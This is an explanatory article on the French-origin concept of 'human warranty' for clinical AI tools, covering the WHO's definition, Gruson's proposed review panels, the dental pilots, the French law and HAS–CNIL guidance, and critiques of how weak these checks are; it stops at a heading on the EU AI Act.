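# Human warranty in clinical AI: how clinicians and patients are meant to check AI tools, and how well the checks work

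## What human warranty means and where the idea came from

Human warranty is the evaluation of a medical AI tool by clinicians and patients, at agreed points of human supervision, while its makers develop it and while doctors use it. The phrase is the World Health Organization's (WHO) translation of the French *garantie humaine*. David Gruson, a former hospital director, and Ethik-IA, the initiative he founded, began promoting the idea in France in 2017, and the WHO included it in its 2021 ethics guidance on AI for health. Supporters of human warranty want clinicians, patients and designers to review together the AI tools that patients' care depends on. Others would rather rely on the doctor who treats the patient, or on measured testing.

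### When people can check a tool

One example is software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes can cause to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. The program learns from many such photographs to flag the eyes that show this damage. Gruson told a French parliamentary hearing that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised its first image-recognition algorithm for the condition in April 2018 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2018). Suppose an eye clinic wants to use such a program, with a doctor reading the results.

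The clinic can start with pre-use evaluation, which means any test of a tool before its output affects a patient's care. The maker might run the program on stored photographs that specialists have already diagnosed. The clinic might then repeat the test on photographs of its own patients, taken with its own camera. Such tests measure results such as the share of diseased eyes that the program misses. But those results describe the program's performance with the patients and equipment in the test, and both can change. If the clinic buys a new camera, starts to screen younger people or installs a software update, the program may get worse without anyone noticing. Such a change in performance after deployment is called drift.

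Once the program is running, the doctor can look at each photograph alongside the program's result before deciding what to do. This case-by-case review is the check best placed to stop an error before it reaches the patient being seen that day. Because it depends on the doctor's attention, it is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. A doctor who has watched the program get four hundred eyes right may glance at the next "no disease" result and move on, even when a small haemorrhage is plainly visible in the photograph. Gruson raised the same worry with the deputies. He said that a doctor given a proposal based on hundreds of thousands of cases, with 99% certainty, might in practice just press the button, whatever the law provided.

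In periodic case review, reviewers re-examine a sample of cases that the tool has already handled. This may be too late for some of those patients, but it may reveal a pattern that no single consultation would show, for instance that the tool began missing cases when the new camera came into use. Gruson proposed that a human-warranty panel (*collège de garantie humaine*) of doctors, other care staff and patient representatives do this, reviewing twenty or thirty records every two or three months. He gave no calculation for those figures.

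### The WHO's definition

The WHO defined human warranty in one paragraph of guidance published in June 2021, which the International Telecommunication Union reissued as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The paragraph falls under the fourth of the guidance's six ethical principles, responsibility and accountability. The WHO writes that human warranty "implies evaluation by patients and clinicians in the development and deployment of AI technologies". People carry it out by applying regulatory principles "upstream and downstream of the algorithm" at points of human supervision, which are stages in a tool's design or use where people must examine it before it proceeds. Professionals, patients and designers identify the critical points through discussion. The WHO adds that regulatory agencies or other supervisory authorities should ultimately validate the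 work.

Gruson's 2018 testimony helps clarify what "upstream" and "downstream" mean. Upstream, he wanted people to check that the health data used by a tool were medically relevant and collected with patients' consent. Downstream, he wanted them to check whether the tool stayed medically effective over time and whether its users supervised it closely enough to control ethical side effects. For the retina program, one point of supervision might be when the maker selects training photographs, and another a few months after the clinic starts using the program.

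The WHO gives the whole exercise a goal, which is to keep the algorithm on a development path that meets three criteria:

- it is medically effective;
- people can interrogate it;
- it is ethically responsible.

The paragraph leaves all three criteria undefined. The first could reasonably require the retina program to find treatable disease in the clinic's own patients, beyond scoring well on stored pictures. "Interrogate" could mean that a doctor can get an explanation of one result, or that an auditor can reconstruct what happened after a mistake. The WHO asks for both under its separate principle on transparency. Ethical responsibility is the broadest criterion and the hardest to fail, because it could cover almost any complaint about a tool but doesn't have to cover any particular one.

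The paragraph also gives no thresholds, sample sizes or test methods. A clinic following it would not learn what share of missed disease is too high, how many photographs to review, how often to review them, or what to do if the patients on a panel wanted to stop using the program and the designers disagreed. A clinic could claim to practise human warranty after a large study with a fixed protocol or after an afternoon's conversation about twenty cases.

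The WHO's paragraph also offers little evidence. Its only citation, to a Council of Europe web page on public debate, supports the clause about consulting patients and the public. The WHO cited no study in which this kind of review had found a faulty tool or made care safer. That is not unusual for a statement of ethical principle, and there may have been little to cite in 2021. The WHO's endorsement is therefore a reason to take the idea seriously as ethics, but it is not evidence that the method works.

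The WHO treats human warranty as one of several safeguards. Under its principle on autonomy, clinicians should be able to override an AI system's decisions. Under its principles on safety and transparency, funders, developers and users have a continuing duty to measure performance. The WHO also asks for rigorous, independently overseen tests in the settings where people will use a tool, broad enough to show differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age. The principles include no rule for cases where shared review, the clinician's judgement and measured testing conflict, such as when a panel is content with the retina program but the clinic's own measurements show it missing more disease than before.

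### How the idea reached the WHO

Gruson described Ethik-IA to the deputies as an academic and citizens' initiative that grew out of an informal group of health professionals interested in digital questions and people who worked on health algorithms. By October 2018 it had been active for a little over a year and had contributed to the public consultation for a mission on AI led by Cédric Villani. It now had a larger opportunity because France was about to revise its bioethics law.

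At the hearing, Gruson first warned of the danger of using too little AI. For example, many French patients with chronic kidney failure were travelling to a dialysis centre three times a week when home dialysis or a transplant would often have suited them better. A simple comparison of public health data between areas could have exposed the problem. Next he warned that heavy regulation would drive patients to tools built elsewhere. A patient whose doctor suspected retinopathy might skip the specialist and email the photograph to an American company, if he could afford it. Gruson then turned to the risks of AI itself. Doctors might in practice hand over their decisions to AI, and patients might hand over their consent. AI could also put unusual patients at risk, because a learning algorithm improves by setting aside outliers, which in medicine are individual people.

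Human warranty was a light rule, as one would expect from someone who ranks the risks in that order. Gruson asked the deputies to add two things to the law: a duty on doctors to tell patients beforehand that an algorithm will be used, and the principle that algorithmic medicine depends on human supervision. Practical methods would follow in good-practice recommendations under the Haute Autorité de santé, the French authority that assesses health products and care. He suggested two methods himself. One was the panel, and the other was a second opinion, in which a doctor who receives an algorithm's proposal consults a more specialised colleague by telemedicine before acting on it. The second method involves reviewing individual cases, so the original idea was wider than the panels people now associate with it.

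This history partly explains why the WHO's paragraph gives so little detail. Gruson wanted legislators to state a principle and leave professionals to work out the methods, and the WHO adopted the principle.

France's national ethics committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique, had already backed the idea in its opinion 129 of 25 September 2018. The endorsement was not independent of Gruson, who told the deputies that he and the committee member Claude Kirchner had co-led the working group on AI and robotics whose conclusions supplied much of the opinion's section on digital technology. *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, an article Gruson published in August 2022, lists three more documents as recognising the idea: the committee's opinion 130, a European Commission white paper of February 2020, and a self-assessment grid that the Haute Autorité de santé published in October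 2020 for AI medical devices whose makers seek public reimbursement. Gruson compiled the list as an advocate of the idea. By then he was also director of the health programme at Luminess, a company that digitises hospital records, and the article promotes its projects.

The WHO convened its expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health in September 2019. Gruson was an observer, not one of the group's experts, but he seems to have strongly influenced the wording. The 2022 article contains a French sentence that matches the WHO's paragraph almost phrase for phrase, including the points of supervision upstream and downstream and the discussion among professionals, patients and designers. The French sentence also has a clause, missing from the WHO's text, saying that supervision should not happen at every step because that would block innovation. Without that clause, a reader of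 the WHO's version could take "critical points" to mean only the places where patients face most danger, but Gruson also used the phrase to limit how much checking anyone should have to do.

The WHO was also premature about French law. In the text that the ITU reissued, the experts described a revision of the bioethics law "endorsed in 2019" that included standards for human warranty. But the law dates from 2 August 2021, after the guidance came out. As Gruson acknowledged, the words *garantie humaine* appear in the bill's explanatory memorandum and impact study but not in the article on AI.

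The WHO has since used the term less but kept the idea. On 18 January 2024 (Baker McKenzie, *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance*, 2024), it issued further guidance on large multimodal models, which accept and produce text, images and other data and underlie many chatbots. A box in the guidance restates the WHO's six principles. Under responsibility and accountability, it still includes evaluation by patients and clinicians and points of supervision upstream and downstream, but it omits the words "human warranty", the three criteria and the final validation by regulators.

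Later in the same guidance, the WHO recommends panels again under a new name. It wants governments to help health professionals and patients take part in "human oversight colleges", which would make sure that new models for clinical decisions are used appropriately and do not undermine patients' rights. The word "college" comes directly from the French *collège*, and a footnote credits a communication from Gruson. The recommendation appears in a chapter on risks that emerge only once a model is in use, including automation bias and answers that change over time. The WHO also asks for compulsory audits by independent third parties when such a model is deployed on a large scale. The published results would be broken down by age, race or disability, and a college would have trouble producing such figures on its own.

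The expert group has since turned to research ethics committees, which approve studies on people. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) criticises these committees for, among other things, examining research too early. Periodic case review addresses a similar complaint about clinical tools, since a group that reviews a tool only at the start will not see drift.

### Warranty, certification and oversight

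"Warranty" is an awkward translation of *garantie*, which can mean an assurance in general, and some English versions use "human guarantee" instead. A warranty is usually a seller's promise that a product will perform as described, with a remedy such as repair or a refund if it doesn't. The clinicians and patients who review the retina program make no such promise. They sell nothing and do not agree to compensate anyone if the program fails. A clinic could have a contractual warranty from the maker without human warranty, or the reverse.

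Human warranty also differs from regulatory certification, in which an authority, or a body acting for one, checks a product against set requirements and decides whether the maker may sell it. At the 2018 hearing, Gruson explained the difference with an example from his time running a university hospital. Before he bought an MRI scanner, he would take medical advice and confirm that the producer had carried out the technical control required for sale. He considered that control essential for AI too, including checks on the code. But he warned the deputies not to confuse it with quality control, by which he meant checking the data that go into a tool and then whether it keeps working for its users. Human warranty is part of quality control. Certification and human warranty are less clearly separated in the WHO's version, where regulators validate the reviewers' work at the end. The WHO does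 not specify whether that validation should be a condition of sale.

Writers most often confuse human warranty with human oversight, the EU AI Act's term for people monitoring, interpreting, overriding or stopping a high-risk AI system. Gruson treats the two as equivalent, and puts "Human Oversight" in brackets after *garantie humaine* when he discusses the draft of the Act. They overlap, since both involve people supervising a tool in use. But a clinic could give its doctors full power to override the retina program without ever asking a patient's opinion of it, and that would be oversight without human warranty. Conversely, a human warranty panel that meets every three months may find that the program has been getting worse, but it cannot stop a wrong result on the day it occurs. The WHO adds to the confusion by calling these panels "human oversight colleges".

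Human warranty certifies a tool in the loose sense that named people have examined it at agreed points and are willing to say what they found. How far others can rely on their findings depends on what they examined. A panel that has reviewed twenty photographs can report that it disagreed with the program's result for one of them, and that the patients' representatives were uneasy about how the clinic explained the results. It would need a test designed to measure how often the program misses disease before it could report that rate.

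## The case for shared review by clinicians, patients and designers

The case for shared review begins with the harm that too much checking could do, which is why Gruson wanted people to supervise only the critical points. He told deputies at a hearing on the bioethics bill on 4 September 2019 that blocking innovation would itself be unethical, as Ethik-IA had already told the national ethics committee (Assemblée nationale, *Commission spéciale chargée d'examiner le projet de loi relatif à la bioéthique*, 2019). At the eye clinic, if a new version of the retina program finds disease that the old one misses, every extra month of review leaves some people untreated.

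In proposals reprinted in Gruson (2019), *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation*, the ethics committee had asked for more: human supervision of every use of digital technology in health, and a human contact at any time for anyone who asked. Taken literally, that would mean someone watching each photograph go through the program. Gruson's critical points make the principle practical, but a lot then depends on choosing the right ones. His example came from the Imagine institute at the Necker hospital in Paris, which had worked with Ethik-IA on a prototype guide to using AI on genomic data. The guide marks a series of sensitive points. It was meant to set a more secure boundary, within which researchers could combine genetic data with patients' observable traits more easily than before.

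Gruson also had a legal reason to concentrate on tools already in use. In December 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union had treated prescription-support software as a medical device, which needs a CE mark to show that it meets EU requirements. Gruson told the deputies that, under this ruling, member states could not require their own prior authorisation in addition, and he thought the same probably held for diagnostic algorithms. If he was right, French legislators who wanted more protection would have to seek it mainly in how hospitals use tools already on sale.

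Users and patients can spot problems that the maker's engineers might never hear of. Gruson compared the algorithm to his car, saying he did not really know how it worked but could tell when it didn't. A nurse at the eye clinic may notice that the program rejects half the photographs from one camera, and a patient may complain that nobody told her software had read her scan. Serge Uzan, vice-president of France's national medical council, gave the deputies a related example, an algorithm tested on American women, who eat differently from European women and have had different treatments. A French clinician has good reason to ask about those differences.

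The comparison with the car overstates how easily users can notice failures, though. A driver can tell when a car has broken down, but when the program wrongly clears a patient, both the patient and the doctor are reassured. Everyday experience will not reveal such errors quickly, which is the best argument for adding a panel to review old cases.

Supporters also expect joint review to build trust. Uzan said that patients are willing to accept AI but remain wary if there is no human warranty. He said most of his consultations ended with a patient asking what he would do if she were his mother. A panel that meets every few months cannot answer that question, but it could give her doctor better grounds for relying on the program or ignoring it. *Plaidoyer IA dans les soins* (2024), a position paper from France Assos Santé, the French federation of patients' associations, calls on those associations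 to take part in the process so that "blind" faith in technology does not widen social divides. This argument for giving patients a say in how hospitals use AI does not depend on their ability to spot wrong diagnoses.

None of this evidence shows that a panel changes how much people trust a tool, and some of it suggests that trust was not especially low. At the 2019 hearing, the deputy Pierre-Alain Raphan cited a recent study in which eight in ten French people favoured the use of AI. Trust is also a doubtful goal on its own, because a panel that reassured patients without finding the tool's faults would leave them worse informed.

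### How a panel would work

Gruson described the panel in his 2019 article and again at the September hearing, and press reports from 2023 add some details. Together, these sources cover most of a procedure that the eye clinic could try to follow.

The clinic would first need members for its panel. In the article, Gruson's panel of care staff and patients' representatives serves one institution or a whole area. At the hearing, Gruson imagined one for a hospital the size of the Pitié-Salpêtrière in Paris. Neither version includes the people who make the tool. *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* (2023), a report in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, describes panels that do include suppliers, along with users and patients' representatives. Designers can explain why the program failed on a photograph and can fix the program. But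 they also have a product to defend, and the descriptions give no rules on how many designers may sit on a panel, whether they vote or who chairs it. They also leave out how a hospital should choose its patient members and whether it should train or pay them.

Gruson wanted cases to be picked in two ways. The panel would look at possible adverse events, using criteria set in advance, such as medical severity or risk factors, and it would also review cases drawn at random. Combining the two makes sense, because a targeted search finds the kinds of trouble that people already expect and a random draw may find others. But Gruson did not say how to divide the twenty or thirty records between the two methods, or who should make the draw. If the maker supplies the files, the panel depends on the maker's honesty. And if the clinic selects only eyes that the program flagged as diseased, the panel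 will never see disease that the program missed.

The members review the records, taking what Gruson calls a second, human look, and ask how they would have handled each case without the AI. They are therefore judging the program against their own judgement, though for some records a better standard exists. If a specialist examined the same eye a month later and found a haemorrhage, the panel could compare the program's result with that finding, but Gruson's accounts do not require this kind of follow-up. They also do not specify whether members should see the program's answer before forming their own. A member who has already read "no disease" is open to the same automation bias as the doctor in the clinic. A patient representative probably cannot read the photograph at all and would have to contribute on other matters, such as what the clinic told the patient.

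At the pace Gruson suggested, the panel would review between 80 and 180 records a year. He said the routine would let people steer the algorithm over time, document its behaviour and control the risk that it gets worse as it learns. He did not address the statistical question of whether so few records can reveal a fault.

Between meetings, patients and professionals who doubted the algorithm's proposal could ask for the second opinion by telemedicine. In the 2019 article, Gruson expects algorithms to eventually become the normal source of a proposed diagnosis, and suggests that France could export its doctors' expertise in checking them.

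The published descriptions of the procedure say little about what happens after the panel finds a problem. Suppose it finds that the program missed three obvious haemorrhages in thirty records. The panel might want the maker to correct the software or retrain it on photographs from the new camera, and the clinic to suspend the program in the meantime. None of the descriptions gives the panel the power to order any of these steps. They also don't say whether the clinic must reply to a recommendation, how soon, or what happens if the patient members want to suspend the program and the doctors don't.

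It is also unclear who would receive the panel's findings. At the hearing Gruson said the panel would pass adverse events up (*faire remonter*), but he did not say to whom. The hospital's management, the maker and the national regulator could all use them. His article calls for an independent outside authority to check that hospitals respect the principles and to commission regular studies of AI's effects, but it does not require panels to report to that authority. He also proposed an annual review in Parliament. The questions he suggested were whether panels existed, whether training was developing and whether the ministry was funding research on supervision, none of which would require a minister to know what errors the panels had found.

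### What is known about the pilots

Of the settings where Ethik-IA's method is said to have been used, dental care is the best documented. The Union française pour la santé bucco-dentaire (UFSBD), a dentists' association for oral health, runs a programme called Oralien for people in care homes. The proceedings of the association's October 2022 conference (UFSBD, 2023) list a talk on human supervision of AI directly after two talks on Oralien. The state paid for a trial of the programme, and its official specification appears in a ministerial order, the *Arrêté du 16 février 2024* (Ministère du travail, de la santé et des solidarités, 2024).

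The document describes careful case-by-case checking by six dentists on the software company's payroll. Twice a year, and in dental emergencies, care-home staff film the inside of a resident's mouth with a smartphone and fill in a short medical questionnaire. An algorithm from the company, Dental Monitoring, analyses the video against criteria set by UFSBD. One of the six dentists then checks the analysis before the home receives a recommendation, which may be a change in daily brushing or a visit to a dentist. The document mentions no human-warranty panel. The closest equivalent is a half-day meeting twice a year between a UFSBD dentist and the home's care manager. Their agenda covers how the staff are getting on and sometimes a particular resident, but not the algorithm.

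The trial was also much smaller than planned. UFSBD expected 2,758 residents in the first year and more than 3,500 in the third, across 48 homes. Enrolment between 2020 and 2023 ranged from 232 to 782 a year, and the ministry cut the funding from about €1.23 million to €418,000. Part of the shortfall was due to Covid, which stopped enrolment from March 2020 until September 2021, according to the evaluation summary from the Ministère de la Santé.

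The most useful number for this debate is how often a dentist corrected the algorithm, and even a small trial could have produced it. The specification proposes many measures, including the number of scans, of residents who needed care and of dentists trained, but not this one. Neither the specification nor either of the two press accounts of the pilots gives the number of records the panel reviewed, or mentions any fault it found or any change made to the software. The dental pilot shows that an organisation can have a dentist check an algorithm's results before they reach a care home, but it offers no evidence yet about shared review.

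AP-HP, the public hospitals group for Paris, and Ethik-IA then launched the conformity label on 1 February 2023. Le Quotidien du Médecin called it the first European label of its kind and reported that eleven pilot schemes already existed, in fields including dental care and monitoring drug side effects. The article gives no criteria for the label, no list of labelled tools and no results from the pilots. Judging by its name, the label concerns whether a tool has human supervision, so a buyer would still want to know how accurate the tool is, for example how many diseased eyes a screening program misses.

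A few months later Gruson told Le Quotidien du Médecin that about a dozen schemes were running, and added radiology, pathology, laboratory medicine and pharmacy to the list. He again gave no figures for cases or faults. He did say that the panels' methods allow professionals to adjust their own practice, which is the only outcome that either article reports. Such adjustments could help patients even if the tool stayed the same. For example, doctors at the eye clinic might learn from a panel that they were dismissing correct warnings. But Gruson invented the method, and he gave no example of a professional who had changed their practice.

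The Haute Autorité de santé's 2020 self-assessment grid, which makers fill in themselves, includes an item on human warranty. Gruson counts its inclusion as one of the principle's main practical successes. The item may well have made companies think about supervision earlier, since reimbursement is worth a good deal to them. But makers are describing their own supervision, at a stage when there may be few real cases to review. Gruson does not quote the item, say how many devices were assessed or refused on that ground, or give an example of a maker that changed its plans, so this evidence does not show what difference the item has made.

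Documents from 2025 and 2026 show widespread use of AI in French hospitals but no working panel. UFSBD's *ORALIEN* (2025), a programme sheet from April of that year, still offers care homes a seven-hour course and remote monitoring, so Oralien is active, but this doesn't establish that a panel is. HAS/CNIL (2026), a draft guide from the Haute Autorité de santé and the data-protection authority, cites a July 2025 survey by the French hospital federation, which found that 65% of public hospitals were already using AI in routine work. Only 110 hospitals took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the figure suggests that a dozen pilot schemes would have covered a small part of what hospitals now use.

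The authorities are now writing their own guidance. The Haute Autorité de santé has added criteria on AI to the sixth cycle of hospital certification, its regular inspection of hospitals. It then set up the working group that wrote the guide, which was open for consultation from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026). The certification criteria could matter more for panels than the label did, because hospitals cannot ignore certification as easily.

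### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about human warranty is that it is vague, and deputies heard it before the law passed. Thibault Bazin told Gruson that the bill's article on AI did not match the virtues its supporters saw in it and was unlikely to inspire confidence. Uzan, speaking for himself and not for the medical council, found the bill offhand about AI. He said most doctors would be unable to explain an algorithm to a patient, yet they would be responsible for the decision. He wanted someone to make the tool safe beforehand, but thought that "as things stand" this guarantee did not exist. Another deputy, Anne-France Brunet, asked whether the panel could protect patients from algorithms built on populations unlike them. Nobody answered her directly, though Uzan later said that control over health AI belonged with the Haute Autorité de santé.

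Gruson replied that the text is deliberately vague so that professionals can choose their methods. At the hearing he warned that every tightening of the text would reduce their capacity to innovate. He suggested that deputies who wanted more protection write the words *garantie humaine* into the law and ask the government to encourage the tools for it, but they did not add the words. By 2023 he expected Afnor, the French standards body, to adopt a standard that autumn covering good practice, including panels set up by designers that include professionals and patients.

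The reply is right about some of the gaps. The critical points for a genomic database differ from those for a retina program, and a statute that listed them would soon be out of date. But the power to suspend a tool, the duty to answer a panel's findings and the place where the panel sends them don't vary much between specialties. Legislators could have settled these in a few lines without slowing engineers down.

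For *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, a master's thesis in medical ethics at the Université de Paris from the same year as the law, Allouche (2021) interviewed seven designers of AI tools and health professionals. She reached a similar conclusion, that the principle was necessary but insufficient. She found that it didn't adequately address who answers for an error and only partly protected doctors and patients. She was more positive about its effect on public acceptance and supervision. She saw the legal framework as a first step towards trust, and thought the principle gave concrete form to the doctor's supervisory role.

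The thesis is modest evidence because it rests on seven interviews, which can reveal problems but cannot show how common they are. None of the interviews were with patients, although the principle gives them a central part. Allouche also defended the thesis in June 2021, before Parliament had adopted the law, so her interviewees were discussing a principle and a bill more than years of practice. Her criticism is a little more convincing because she seems sympathetic to Gruson, whom her acknowledgements thank as someone who inspires vocations.

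Cost is a simpler objection, but it is hard to settle because the published descriptions contain no budget. If five members spend ten minutes together on each of 80 to 180 records, the panel uses roughly 67 to 150 hours of people's time a year, before anyone prepares the files or writes up the findings. A large hospital could manage that for one important tool, but twenty tools would be a serious commitment, and a small clinic might struggle with even one. Supporters can fairly answer that checking every step would cost far more, and that a panel shared across an area, which Gruson's article allows, would spread the work. But a shared panel has to divide its attention among more tools and more kinds of patients. By comparison, Oralien has priced case-by-case review into its service, with an average fee of about €102 per resident per year that explicitly includes the dentist's check of the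 algorithm's analysis.

Without dedicated money, the scheme has to rely on volunteers. Hospitals and makers choose whether to set up a panel, and those that do may already have tools that work well, because a company that suspects a problem has less reason to invite patients and outside doctors to review its cases. Panel members may also have to work unpaid, which favours retired people and staff whose managers can spare them, so the panel may miss the patients for whom the tool works worst.

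*IA et santé* (2024), a set of proposals from the French think tank Terra Nova, recommends recognising this kind of quality work in the indicators used to judge hospitals and community practitioners. It also recommends encouraging pilots in which insurers consider human warranty when deciding whether to cover an AI system. Either change would give a reluctant hospital a reason to join. Insurers might also demand the figures that are missing so far, because a panel that cannot report its findings is of little use to them. But if the indicator only records whether a panel exists, hospitals can satisfy it with a panel that does very little.

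The last objection is that the people making the case may have a conflict of interest. Gruson told the deputies in September 2019 that he had joined Jouve, a French company with data centres, in mid-July. His 2022 article describes how Luminess, his employer by then, supports hospitals' AI strategies, including the "positive ethical regulation" part. In the 2023 interview he said that the Ethik-IA team was receiving many requests to build human supervision schemes. Ethik-IA therefore helps to design the supervision and also backs the label that certifies it. Neither the article nor the interview mentions fees or a rule separating the two roles.

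The idea may still be right. People often sell what they believe in, Gruson was open with the deputies about his new job, and AP-HP, a large public institution, is involved in the label. But nearly all the positive accounts of the pilots come from him or from reports of his launches, so they are best treated as one source. His own principles include a remedy, independent outside supervision. For the label, that would mean an assessor who had no part in building the panels and who could open their files and publish the number of records reviewed, the faults found and what the makers did about them.

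## The case for the treating clinician as the final check

Under most rules on clinical AI, the professional in charge of the patient has to approve each decision that a tool contributes to. At the eye clinic, the retina program may report "no disease", but the ophthalmologist decides whether the patient goes home and answers for the outcome. This case-by-case review is simpler than a panel and needs no new institution. It also covers every patient, whereas a panel on Gruson's schedule would review 80 to 180 records a year.

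### What a clinician can add

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for letting a person overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, however good the formula's record, because the formula doesn't take broken legs into account.

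Doctors often know facts of this kind. The retina program receives a photograph, while the ophthalmologist may also know that the patient is pregnant, which can make retinopathy progress faster, or that she began seeing dark specks last week. Either fact could justify an early follow-up after a clear result. But the argument holds only when the doctor has an extra fact and gives it the right weight. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned in 1989 that clinicians left to themselves seem to find too many exceptions.

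The doctor can also get more information. If the photograph is blurred, she can dilate the pupil and look at the retina directly, or order a scan. A panel that meets two months later can't do this because it has only the file, and neither can an engineer who has only the pictures in a test set. This advantage is largest for tools that advise on a patient who is in the room. It is smaller when a radiologist reads scans from another town, or when a program predicts an illness that nobody can yet see.

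The treating clinician is also accountable to the patient, who can learn her name, ask her for reasons and complain to the body that licenses her. Several people share responsibility for a panel's judgement, and none of them has met the patient. Having to explain a decision should also encourage care, though experiments would have to show whether it makes doctors better at noticing a tool's errors. Many decisions also depend on what the patient wants as well as on what the photograph shows. Two people with the same early damage may reasonably choose different treatments, so someone has to discuss the options with each of them.

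This view appeals to professional bodies. In a summary for its members, the French occupational therapists' association, ANFE (2026), accepts that AI can help to structure and rephrase a therapist's reasoning but denies that it can observe, feel, decide or carry clinical responsibility. It says therapists should keep interviewing patients directly and validate every suggestion from an algorithm. It lists *garantie humaine* as one of three safeguards, with experimentation and traceability, and makes the individual therapist the guarantor of the final decision. This differs greatly from the WHO's definition, in which patients also evaluate the tool, and shows how easily the term can come to mean only a professional's approval.

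### The French article on AI

When Parliament revised the bioethics law in 2021, its article 17 added article L. 4001-3 to the public health code. The new article applies when a health professional decides to use a medical device whose algorithm learned from "massive data", for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It has four parts:

- The professional must make sure that the patient has been informed and, where appropriate, told of the resulting interpretation.
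- The professionals concerned must know that the device is in use, and must have access to the patient data it used and to its results.
- The designers must make sure that users can get an explanation of how the algorithm works.
- The health minister, after consulting the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS) and the data-protection authority CNIL, must issue an order setting out which devices the article covers and how professionals should use them.

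Access to the data and an explanation of the algorithm both help the treating clinician check a result. At the eye clinic, the ophthalmologist must be able to see the photograph the program analysed as well as its answer, and the maker must be able to explain the program to her. The maker owes this explanation to users, which in practice means doctors, and patients hear it through their doctor, if at all. Uzan had told deputies that most doctors could not explain an algorithm to a patient, and the third part of the article comes closest to addressing that problem.

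The article doesn't use the words *garantie humaine* or mention panels or the review of past cases, and it gives patients no role in judging a tool. More surprisingly, it doesn't require the doctor to validate the tool's output. It presupposes that a professional is deciding. The duty to decide personally comes from older law. France's code of medical ethics already made each doctor responsible for her own decisions and acts, and required her to give a diagnosis the time it needs.

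Earlier drafts would have given later reviewers more information. *Amendement n° 1469* (Berta, 2020), which the deputies adopted that summer, required a traceable record of what the algorithm did and of the data it used. The following year the same rapporteur replaced that text with *Amendement n° 1042* (Berta, 2021), which dropped the sentence on traceability and gave the professionals concerned access to the patient's data and the results. The change matters little to a doctor treating one patient, but it may seriously hinder a panel that wants to reconstruct forty cases from last spring, because access is useful only if someone has kept the records.

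The 2021 amendment also required doctors to make sure that patients had been informed *beforehand*, as Gruson had asked in 2018, but the enacted text lacks the word "beforehand". In the English translation published by French Business Law, a legal website, the professional must ensure that the person "has been informed". An ophthalmologist could read this as allowing her to mention the program only when she explains the result.

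The article is also narrow. It covers medical devices, so it probably excludes software that drafts a letter to the family doctor. It probably also excludes devices that follow rules written by hand. The minister's order was supposed to clarify what the article covers. The French technology news site Clubic reported that the implementing texts were still being prepared when the authorities issued their guide to AI in care, more than five years after the law. Doctors therefore must inform patients about a class of devices that the government has not yet defined.

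### The HAS–CNIL guide

That guide is now the fullest official description of what a French clinician should do with an AI tool. HAS and CNIL adopted the final version on 18 November 2026, after a public consultation in the spring, and published it on 27 November as *IA en contexte de soins : accompagner le bon usage*. According to Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, it applies to hospitals, clinics, health centres and private practices, and to any AI system used in care, whether or not the system is a medical device. It therefore covers the letter-writing software that article L. 4001-3 probably does not cover.

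The guide creates no new obligations. Each of its eleven sheets sets out the existing law and then adds principles of good practice. Le Fil IA's *La HAS et la CNIL publient un guide commun de onze fiches* (2026), an unedited, AI-written summary, counts 72 non-binding principles, 25 of them priorities. That is consistent with Clubic's description of one to three priorities per sheet.

Suppose the ophthalmologist works in private practice and wants to buy the retina program. Clubic's account of the guide describes most of the steps she would take. Before buying, she writes down what she needs and checks that the software has a CE mark. She adds it to a list of the practice's AI tools, which she updates at least once a year. The law requires her to train in its use, and the contract can oblige the supplier to help her. When the program reports on a patient, she supervises the result and validates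 any decision based on it. She keeps the program's results and any activity logs she controls. If the program contributes to a serious incident, she reports it to the national medicines agency, ANSM.

The rule on validation is central to the clinician's role and is the hardest to verify. The ophthalmologist can validate a result by enlarging the photograph and looking for haemorrhages, or by clicking a button while she reaches for the next file, and the entry in the record is the same either way. For clinics and hospitals, the list of tools and staff training will count towards the 2027 version of HAS certification, and inspectors can check those far more easily than whether a doctor paid attention.

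Training is a weak point. Le Fil IA cites an Ifop survey of 1,051 French hospital workers, conducted from June to September 2025, in which 32% used generative AI through their own personal tools and only 6% had received training. The survey covered hospital staff in general, not only doctors, and a chatbot on a nurse's phone differs from a certified imaging program. Still, the rules rely too heavily on a final check by someone who has never learned how a tool fails. The guide recommends that each organisation's charter on AI use cover these unapproved tools as well as the approved ones.

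When software records a consultation and drafts the notes, the doctor's check can be final. The guide requires her to delete the audio once she has validated the transcript, so nobody else can later compare the two. Deleting the audio protects the patient's privacy. But if the software left out an allergy and the doctor missed the omission, a panel that opened the file three months later could not use the recording to find the error.

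Teston reports that HAS and CNIL also encourage organisations to examine how a tool changes the division of work and the steps at which people verify results, and to involve those affected. CNIL's (2026) consultation questionnaire shows that the draft had one sheet on automated decisions and human control and others on checking a tool against local conditions and tracking its performance, so the authorities had at least separated the doctor's check from measurement. However, Clubic's account of the final text mentions no panel of colleagues and patients, and says that the professional in charge must validate each decision.

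According to Next's *La Haute Autorité de santé dit oui à l'IA*, an earlier HAS guide, published in October 2025 and limited to generative AI, advises professionals to treat each answer as a proposal and to ask themselves from time to time whether and how often they have had to correct the tool. The dental pilot never published its correction rate. A low rate could mean that the tool is good or that its user has stopped checking, so it would need to be compared with the rate on cases whose right answer is known. But a sudden rise would be a useful warning of drift, and counting corrections would take very little effort.

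Spain's health ministry takes much the same position. Its August 2026 guide, as reported in El Correo Gallego's *Sanidad fija límites al uso de la IA en las consultas* (2026), rules out autonomous clinical decisions and requires "meaningful human supervision", especially for high-risk systems. Professionals must check the tool's recommendations and document the decisions they base on them. If they also noted in those records when they disagreed with the tool, a hospital could count the disagreements without setting up anything new.

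### What the EU AI Act requires

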